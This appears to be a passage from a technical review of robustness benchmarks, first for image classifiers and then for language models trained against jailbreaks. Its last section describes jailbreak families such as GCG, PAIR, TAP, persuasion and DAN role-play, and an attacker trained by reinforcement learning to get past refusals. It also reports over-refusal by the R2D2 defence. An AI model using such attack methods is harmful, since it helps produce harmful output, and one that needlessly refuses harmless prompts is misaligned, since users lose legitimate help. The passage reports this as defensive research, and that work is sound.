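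Without the corruption that resembles impulse noise, the ratios for the two noise-based methods, ANT and Patch Gaussian, are close to zero. AugMix and both versions of DeepAugment keep between a third and two fifths of their gains. This column is a little harsh because it excludes one of the largest improvements for most methods, but the corruption's similarity to impulse noise is a reason to exclude it regardless of the scores. The noise-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues had a similarly low ratio, 0.08, on ImageNet-C's own non-noise corruptions.

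AutoAugment's result also depends on the checkerboard corruption, where it was the only method to do much better than the baseline (43.8% error against 49.4%), perhaps because its geometric changes leave empty areas in the picture. When Mintun and colleagues dropped both the checkerboard and blue sample noise, AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) had almost the same error as the baseline (57.4%). AugMix still had a useful lead, at 54.3%.

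DeepAugment with AugMix, the best method, lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles. Some methods raised the error on particular corruptions. ANT, for example, raised it from 49.4% to 56.9% on the checkerboard and from 71.7% to 75.5% on plasma noise.

The ratios were higher on the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, which uses a partly different set of ten corruptions, but the methods ranked in the same order: 0.33 for Patch Gaussian, 0.70 for AugMix and 0.80 for AutoAugment. Noise training again had a drawback, as Patch Gaussian raised the error on transverse chromatic aberration, which separates the colours of a picture sideways, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

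### Whether the new set is simply harder

Matching the baseline's error shows that the new corruptions are no harder for an ordinary classifier, but they might still be hard for any method to improve on. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five published models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation.

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures | 38.1% | 39.2% |
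| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50d | 44.4% | 41.6% |

The control models' errors were no higher on average on the new set, and three of the five had lower ones. The Instagram-trained model beat the ResNet-50 baseline by 20 points on ImageNet-C and by 18.5 on the new set. Better architectures and more training data therefore helped on these corruptions, so the difficulty of the test is unlikely to explain the augmentation methods' losses. The control is imperfect because Noisy Student also uses augmentation, but if that mattered, the control models should have done worse on the new set.

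The result for Stylized-ImageNet is harder to explain, because its repainted pictures do not look like any corruption in ImageNet-C, but only a third of its gain carried over to the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps with fine-grained distortions, which are less common in the new set. If so, a method can help more on one test than on another even when its training images resemble neither.

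### The defence that the corruptions were excluded

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) had already tried to avoid training on the test corruptions. It started from the image changes used by AutoAugment and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square) because these overlapped with ImageNet-C. It also added no noise or blur. According to the paper, the classifier was exposed to the test corruptions only at test time.

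They also removed the same overlapping operations from a rival method, AutoAugment, and replaced the Gaussian noise in another, Patch Gaussian, with uniform noise because the test includes Gaussian noise. Few papers in this literature document the separation as carefully. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, likewise state that neither DeepAugment's augmentations nor AugMix's overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions.

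Excluding a corruption from training by name does not exclude changes that produce similar images. AugMix makes three altered versions of each picture, applying one to three randomly chosen changes to each. It then blends the three with random weights and blends the result with the original. The permitted changes include rotation and shifting, so AugMix regularly overlays displaced copies of a picture. In the toy experiment, this produced something close to motion blur. Replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise has the same weakness.

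DeepAugment may have a similar problem. It randomly disturbs the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes each picture through it. A disturbed compression network could plausibly produce blur or something like JPEG artefacts, but this is a guess because Mintun and colleagues did not publish distances for DeepAugment.

The defence is still partly right. AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C-bar by 5.3 points, and combining it with DeepAugment lowered it by 9.4, more than Patch Gaussian gained on ImageNet-C itself. Mintun and colleagues give a reason for optimism about such broad methods: adding many dissimilar changes to the training does little harm as long as one similar to the test corruption is also present, so a method can cover many kinds of corruption at once. A gain that comes from resemblance is also useful if the corruptions in real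 use look like those in ImageNet-C, because it should carry over to them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* finds that methods which help on ImageNet-C also help on naturally blurry photographs.

Some developers now report results on both benchmarks. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives accuracy on the original and the dissimilar corruptions for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This is an improvement, but developers who know both sets when designing a method can fit it to the second as easily as to the first.

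### Corruptions in web-scale training data

Developers who train on ImageNet can at least list the augmentations they apply, but those who train on hundreds of millions of web images usually don't know what corruptions the images contain besides blur and JPEG artefacts.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 with ImageNet-R, their test set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on this set from 57.5% to 24.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet cut its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Instagram is full of drawings and paintings, whereas ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave them out. Without examining the training pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues could not determine whether renditions were new to the Instagram model.

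Exposure to a corruption during training does not guarantee robustness to it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. The edits changed the models' internal descriptions of the pictures enough that Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, and accuracy fell on tasks that use those descriptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models which combine vision and language are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling. Testing a model on corruptions that are common on the web can therefore still reveal weaknesses, but it can't show how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

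### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for that purpose, with six distortions that they expected to be rare even in web data:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitch** shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
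- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** scatters small patches of other photographs over it.

Each corruption has five levels of strength. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and are sorted into 16 broad classes, as in the laboratory study by Geirhos and colleagues, so random guessing again scores 6.25%.

The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is suggestive but indirect. A search of LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, easily turned up images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models also score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION is farther from LAION-C (about 70) than from ImageNet-C (about 40).

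The low scores are the weakest of these arguments. Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models and set the top strength so that either people or a ViT-B transformer could only guess. Models would therefore do badly on LAION-C even if the web contained plenty of similar pictures. The distance measure has a related problem, because a stronger distortion can move pictures further from ordinary ones even if it is familiar. None of these arguments rests on a count of the glitched or mosaic pictures in LAION. The glitch effect follows a publicly available program for making such images, so LAION presumably contains some. It seems safe to say that the six distortions are rarer than blur, but not that they are absent.

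The six distortions do not destroy the information in the pictures. When Li and colleagues trained ViT-H, a large transformer, on these distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose its class, with small bonuses for high accuracy. The practice rounds used other distortions so that people could not get used to the ones in the test. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are well behind today's models.

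| | All six | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Glitch | Vertical lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% |
| EVA-02-L | 66.8% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% |
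| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7% | 70.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Best human | 55.2% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% |
| Average human | 47.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% |

On LAION-C, the best models beat the best human score by about twelve points. In a 2018 laboratory comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, people did far better than ordinary networks on most distortions. If LAION-C's distortions are new to the models, exposure to the test corruptions can't fully explain this progress.

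The models' lead comes entirely from three of the six distortions, though. On the luminance checkerboard, shapes and stickers, EVA-G averages 77% and the best human scores average 47%. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitch, the best human scores average 64%, compared with 63% for EVA-02-L and 58% for EVA-G. The best human scores are a demanding standard because they combine the best results of different people, each of whom saw only two of the distortions.

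Shapes and stickers test how well a model handles pictures with hidden parts, and some of the models had been trained on something similar. EVA and BEiT learn through masked image modelling, in which the developer hides patches of a picture and trains the model to fill them in. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the high scores on covered pictures. Their main comparison includes 16 image classifiers, and the four trained this way have the highest sticker scores, from 34.6% to 53.4%. None of the other twelve exceeds 24.6%. This looks like another case in which the exact corruption is new but the model was trained on images with a similar effect. The pattern does not extend to the shapes, on which BEiT-v2-L scores only 11.8%.

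The models may also be solving a different problem. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues believe that models then rely on what remains of the background. The pattern of mistakes is consistent with this. Models and people score between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement in their mistakes, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

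LAION-C changes the ranking of models, but less than ImageNet-C-bar changed the ranking of augmentation methods. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between LAION-C and ImageNet-C was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models kept their order.

### Removing test-like pictures from CLIP's training data

To measure how much a model's performance depends on exposure to familiar distortions, researchers have to retrain it without them, because testing on rare distortions can't show this. Two studies did this with CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with their captions, and came to opposite conclusions.

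In the earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on sketches and on the renditions in ImageNet-R. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when nothing in its training data closely resembled them, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate.

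Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed every training picture that was more similar to a test picture than any picture in ImageNet's training set, and trained CLIP from scratch. Removing 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures lowered its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A similar removal for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage on sketches. They concluded that similar training pictures were not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

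But the procedure left most sketches in the training data. For example, if the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the pruned collection, or more than ten million, were still renditions.

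This time they removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to tell these apart. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural, which left 57 million pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained on collections of the same size.

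| Training pictures | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural pictures. Putting 13 million renditions back restored the lost accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues still found some transfer, because models that had seen more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

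The two results are consistent because the studies removed different things from the training data. The first removed close copies of the test pictures but kept other pictures in the same style, much as AugMix excluded the named corruptions but kept changes with similar effects. Only the second held the test style out of training, and most of the apparent robustness to renditions disappeared.

Both studies concern artistic style, and corruptions may not behave the same way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other differences between training and test data, but warn that some would be hard to define well enough to train a classifier on. Blur and compression look like such cases. Sketches are usually easy to recognize, but sharpness varies by degrees. And so many web pictures are JPEG files that removing every compressed one might leave very little to train on.

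## Comparisons across many vision models

A developer choosing between published models may only need a test to rank their robustness correctly. A matched test could do this even if it overstates every score. Suppose three models classify 50%, 60% and 70% of pictures correctly under a familiar attack, and 25%, 30% and 35% under an unfamiliar one. Each model's score is twice as high under the familiar attack, but the ranking is the same.

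More generally, the scores of many models may lie close to a line:

held-out score ≈ a + b × matched score

Any positive slope b then preserves the ranking. The slope is also much like a transfer ratio, except that it compares a model with a weaker model instead of an untreated one. If one model leads another by ten points on the matched test, it should lead by about 10b points on the held-out test. R² measures how well the line fits. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line and 0 if the matched score does not help predict the held-out score.

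### Predicting robustness to new pictures and new attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard public leaderboard for adversarially trained models. The leaderboard evaluates them with AutoAttack within the same pixel bounds that developers use in training, so it is a matched test. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because developers might otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack.

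Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, examined whether such scores predict robustness under other conditions. They collected 706 models, all but 15 of them trained against L∞ or L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and changed the test in two ways:

- **Dataset shifts** keep the training attack but change the pictures. There are 23 of these: ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types, plus four natural variants each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs and artistic renditions.
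- **Attack shifts** keep the pictures but change the attack. The six new attacks are a larger radius, a different Lp norm, two perceptual attacks, recolouring and spatial warping.

Depending on the training set and attack, average robust accuracy fell by 18 to 27 points under the dataset shifts and by 18 to 42 points under the attack shifts. These are raw gaps, so they partly reflect harder tests.

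The matched score predicted robustness well under most dataset shifts, with R² above 0.9, but less well under noise, fog, contrast and some of the natural variants. When the attack changed, the quality of the prediction depended heavily on how similar the two attacks were. R² was above 0.7 between different Lp attacks in every set-up. For L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, R² was close to zero for spatial warping and one of the perceptual attacks, although the matched score predicted robustness to recolouring.

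The table shows the robust accuracy of six of the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models. The last column ranks models by the average of their scores on the two kinds of shift.

| Defence | Training attack | Dataset shifts | Attack shifts | Matched rank | Shifted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated pictures | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing, which combines two networks | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
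| HAT, which aims to lose less ordinary accuracy | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
| One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

The model trained on generated pictures leads the one-step model by 27 points on the training attack, 19 under the dataset shifts and 11 under the attack shifts. The transfer ratio of its lead is therefore 0.70 for new pictures and 0.40 for new attacks. Li and colleagues point out that models with higher matched scores lose more points under the shifts, which they call diminishing returns. But these two models lose about the same proportion of their matched scores, since each keeps between 57% and 58%.

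Hypersphere embedding is an exception to the pattern. On the training attack, it scores 17 points below the model trained on generated pictures, but on the new attacks it scores 10 points above that model. Gradient masking could produce a similar advantage, so this result is worth checking with attacks that do not follow the gradient.

Li and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical model with 100% matched accuracy. For L∞ training on CIFAR-10, they predicted 66% under the dataset shifts and 52% under the attack shifts. The second figure is a doubtful upper limit, because the line fits several of the new attacks badly and adaptive smoothing already reaches 46.7%. The slopes are more informative. For ImageNet images with fog, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of matched robustness would bring only about one more point in fog.

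### Good averages and bad worst cases

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against 180 attacks. These covered nine types (L1, L2, L∞, two JPEG attacks, spatial warping, elastic warping, recolouring and perceptual attacks) at twenty strengths each. None of the defences had been trained on more than about 12% of the attacks.

They scored each model with a competitiveness ratio. For an attack P,

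CR(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc*(P)

where acc(P) is the model's accuracy under P and acc*(P) is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly against P. This resembles the UAR score, but it divides separately at each attack strength. One leaderboard uses a model's average CR, and the other uses its lowest.

The best average score was 67.8, for a method that learns to generate training noise and also trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and extra data. L2 training with generated pictures came second, with 65.4. Neither was in the top three on the worst-case leaderboard, and every defence did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Perceptual adversarial training with the penalty on feature variation had the best worst-case score, at only 3.3, followed by perceptual training alone (3.0) and a method that uses random perturbations instead of attacks (2.5). These three ranked fourth to sixth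 by average score and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures, at about 72%.

The differences between 2.5 and 3.3 are too small to matter much. The worst-case score can also depend largely on one type of attack, as it did on elastic warping when Dai and colleagues tested the effect of extra training data. But the worst-case score shows that a model can have a good average over 180 attacks and still fail almost completely against one of them.

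Changes that improved the average did not reliably improve the worst case. Adding a million generated images to perceptual training raised the average CR to 69.1 but left the lowest CR about the same. Longer training raised the average CR but reduced the lowest. Smaller ResNets did better than larger ones on both measures. In OODRobustBench, however, larger published ImageNet models did better, with ResNet-152 scoring 11.6 points higher than ResNet-50 on the training attack and 3.5 points higher on the new ones.

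### The dispute over natural changes

Even a ranking that holds across artificial perturbations might not hold for unaltered photographs. Two studies from 2020 came to opposite conclusions about this.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included 38 corruptions, several pixel attacks and seven natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 (a repeat of the original ImageNet collection process), objects in unusual scenes and neighbouring video frames. They compared the models by effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy. They based the prediction on 78 models without robustness training.

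Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness on the pixel attacks. Taori and colleagues concluded that current synthetic tests are at best weak predictors of natural robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, as a natural counterpart to ImageNet-C's artificial blurs. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C (larger models, self-attention, data augmentation and pretraining) also helped on these photographs. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had the lowest error on the photographs, and it also cut a ResNet-50's error on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%.

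The results on their other two datasets are more like those of Taori and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of similar pictures and 56.7% of French ones, and the best augmentation reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. On clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was visible, AugMix raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.3, about as much as its improvement on ordinary clothing photographs would predict.

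The data therefore conflict less than the conclusions do. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R too, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. There was also little effective robustness to predict on ImageNetV2, where even the main outliers among the more accurate models had only about two points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a natural change with a close counterpart in ImageNet-C, the case in which one would most expect the gains to carry over.

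Perceptual similarity might explain both results. The artificial blur in ImageNet-C looks like real blur, but none of the benchmark's corruptions resemble French architecture. The distance that Mintun and colleagues used to predict errors on artificial corruptions could measure this similarity, but neither 2020 study measured how similar its synthetic tests were to its natural ones. Similarity also doesn't obviously explain ImageNet-R, where augmentation helped even though paintings and embroidery don't look much like the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes models rely less on texture, which would help with renditions and blur but not with unfamiliar buildings.

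### Choosing corruptions that predict natural robustness

A year later, in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) still treated the conflict as unresolved and asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to how much training on one corruption helped with the others. Five of the categories correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

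Across 21 models tested on all 40 corruptions, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. A model's robustness to one kind of blur therefore predicts its robustness to another fairly well, but barely predicts its robustness to a change of colour.

To find out what makes a good benchmark, Laugros and colleagues generated 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each of several designs. They compared the models' robustness on each selection with their robustness on five natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

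| Synthetic test | Number of corruptions | Correlation with natural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three corruptions each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three categories, two each | 6 | 0.694 |
| Six categories, one each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Six categories, two each | 12 | 0.740 |
| Six categories, three each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Covering more categories improved the prediction even with the same number of corruptions. Balancing the corruptions across categories also helped. When the researchers replaced corruptions in the twelve-corruption tests so that some categories dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

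These improvements over ImageNet-C are modest for a sample of 21 models, and they vary between natural tests. The largest was on ImageNet-R, where the correlation rose from 0.565 to 0.707 with the eighteen-corruption tests. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C was still the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

That 0.857 correlation is surprisingly high compared with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same natural test set. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered pictures without subtracting the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. If more accurate models tend to lose less on every test, their accuracy could account for much of the correlation. A developer who only wants to choose the best existing model can still use such a correlation, but it is weaker evidence that a new robustness method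 will work on natural photographs.

### What a correlation can hide

A strong correlation may arise mainly because the models are similar. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models in OODRobustBench themselves, using many architectures but mostly four related training methods. When they removed the weaker models, which were mostly their own, R² fell considerably for noise, fog, frost, contrast and glass blur. They attribute this to the greater variety of training methods among the published models. For L2-trained CIFAR-10 models, the weaker and stronger groups followed different lines. The fitted line is therefore least reliable for new training methods, where developers would most like to use it.

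A line fitted to hundreds of models can also hide serious failures in individual models. The HAT model in the table above lost 46 points of robust accuracy when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pictures, while the average loss was 9 points. Three other published models trained with the same method did not have such a large drop, so knowing the method would not have been enough to predict the failure.

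A score that predicts robustness well can become a weaker predictor when developers optimize for it directly. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of robustness on newly collected datasets, yet training on those corruptions gave models no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. CARD-Deck, which led a public leaderboard for corruptions, correctly classified 83.5% of pictures under OODRobustBench's dataset shifts, but only 1.0% of ordinary test pictures under an L∞ attack. On ImageNet-UA, strong L∞ training raised the score on L∞ attacks but lowered the average on other attacks.

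Results also depend on which models are compared. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends on several natural shifts but not for L∞ robustness, because ordinary models have almost none, while several specialised methods provide a fair amount. Rankings may also change with severity. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of shift gets only slightly stronger, and finds similar brittleness in large pretrained models.

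When a comparison includes web-trained and vision-language models, the same test can also resemble one model's training data but not another's. The LAION-C study by Li and colleagues adds that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era robustness tests are approaching the maximum, which makes the best models hard to tell apart. Most of the ImageNet-C ranking held on LAION-C, so ImageNet-C scores are still some guide to robustness on unfamiliar distortions, but not enough to choose between two models with similar scores.

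## Language models trained on some attacks and tested on others

Most of the evidence for language models comes from studies that train a model on one kind of attack prompt and report separate success rates for other kinds. These studies reach different conclusions about how much of the gain in robustness carries over, partly because they categorize prompts differently.

### What counts as a family of prompts

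Researchers usually name a family after the method that produces the prompts:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Optimised strings | GCG, AutoPrompt |
| Iterative rewriting by another model | PAIR, TAP |
| Persuasion | PAP |
| Role-play, often written by people | the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts |
| Translation | requests in less widely used languages |
| Multi-turn pressure | Crescendo |

These families overlap, since a model that rewrites prompts can arrive at role-play or persuasion without being told to. The labels also vary between papers. *MixAT* (2025), a defence paper, groups an attack called AutoDAN with PAIR and TAP, while *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) groups it with GCG as an optimisation method. Two different attacks from 2023 also share the name AutoDAN. *CHASE* calls PAIR a multi-turn attack because it reacts to refusals, but none of the main comparisons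 below includes a conversation that builds up pressure over several turns.

Two attack methods with different names can produce similar prompts. For images, Mintun and colleagues measured how close a training augmentation was to a test corruption, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for prompts. A test on an attack with a new name may therefore use prompts that closely resemble those used in training. The defences below all change the model itself, but separate prompt filters raise the same problem.

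### R2D2 and the optimised-string attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and defences. It also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), an early form of adversarial training for refusals that trains only against GCG.

GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a seven-billion-parameter model, which is too slow to run from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, they updated eight of these against the current model and trained the model on those eight. The training lowered the probability of the harmful answer and raised the probability of a fixed refusal. It also included ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful.

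Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base model. The table gives attack success rates on 200 self-contained harmful requests. Each transfer ratio is the fall in an attack's success rate divided by the fall in GCG's success rate.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 90.5% | 0.0% | |
| AutoPrompt | 79.5% | 0.0% | 0.88 |
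| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.96 |
| Human-written prompts | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| Stochastic few-shot (another model writes the prompts) | 77.0% | 47.0% | 0.33 |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 0.14 |
| PAP | 31.1% | 20.7% | 0.11 |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 0.07 |
| No attack, plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.91 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely on these requests but had little effect on PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG and suggest training on several different attacks.

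The last row makes the high ratios less impressive. Zephyr complied with 83% of harmful requests without any attack, so any training that taught it to refuse would have lowered most of the other rates. The 78-point fall on human-written prompts may come more from learning to refuse harmful requests in general than from learning to resist attacks.

R2D2 also seems to have learned to refuse strange-looking strings. On 100 harmful requests that came with background text, it complied with 48% of the plain requests but only 21% of those attacked with GCG. Three other optimised-string attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Adding these strings would be unlikely to reduce compliance if the model were responding only to the request.

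### The methods that followed

Training a small model with R2D2 took more than 100 GPU-hours, and most later methods were designed to use less compute. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of searching for attack text, so it can use gradients directly. Latent adversarial training does the same to deeper layers. MixAT perturbs the embeddings of both plain harmful requests and persuasive rewrites of them.

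*MixAT* compares several of these methods on Zephyr 7B. The "any attack" column shows the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
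| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasion (PAP) only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Persuasion training transferred almost fully to PAIR and TAP (ratios of 0.97 and 0.94) but only weakly to GCG (0.35). This makes sense if transfer depends on how similar the attacks' text is, since PAP, PAIR and TAP all produce fluent rewrites and GCG doesn't. MixAT's 12.5% under GCG is better evidence of transfer, because this version was never trained on GCG prompts.

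The R2D2 row in the MixAT table is hard to reconcile with HarmBench. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 7.5% in the MixAT table and 57.5% in HarmBench, while PAP's is 65.0% in the MixAT table and 20.7% in HarmBench. The MixAT rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 requests, but even with so few, a 50-point difference is far too large to be sampling error. The two studies must have run or scored the attacks differently, for example by using different models to rewrite the prompts. A transfer ratio for PAIR therefore depends on how the study ran and scored the attack, and R2D2's low ratios for PAIR and TAP are less certain than they look.

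R2D2 also refused most harmless prompts that merely looked suspicious, as its XSTest score of 33.6% shows. This problem barely showed up in HarmBench's check of general quality, which used MT-Bench to grade ordinary conversations out of ten. R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar Mistral model. Some of its robustness presumably came from refusing too much.

### CHASE and the choice of training attacks

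R2D2 and MixAT differ in training method as well as in the attacks used for training. Markasserithodi and colleagues varied only the attacks. They trained two defenders from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same procedure and settings, one on prompts collected from PAIR and the other on prompts from an attacker they had trained by reinforcement learning.

That attacker received no examples of known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender's refusals and one for preserving the original request. If the scores were added, an attacker could do well by changing a harmful request into a harmless one that the defender would answer. Multiplying them removes most of the reward for this.

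The researchers then trained each defender in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing, with a bonus for well-explained refusals. After this stage, the CHASE defender refused only 48% of the attacker's rewrites. In the second stage, they sampled many answers from it, kept the best refusals and trained it on those, together with an equal number of harmless prompts with helpful answers.

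They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is, up to 1. The scores in the table are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on discovered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 (−79%) | 0.508 (−24%) |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 (−11%) | 0.270 (−50%) |
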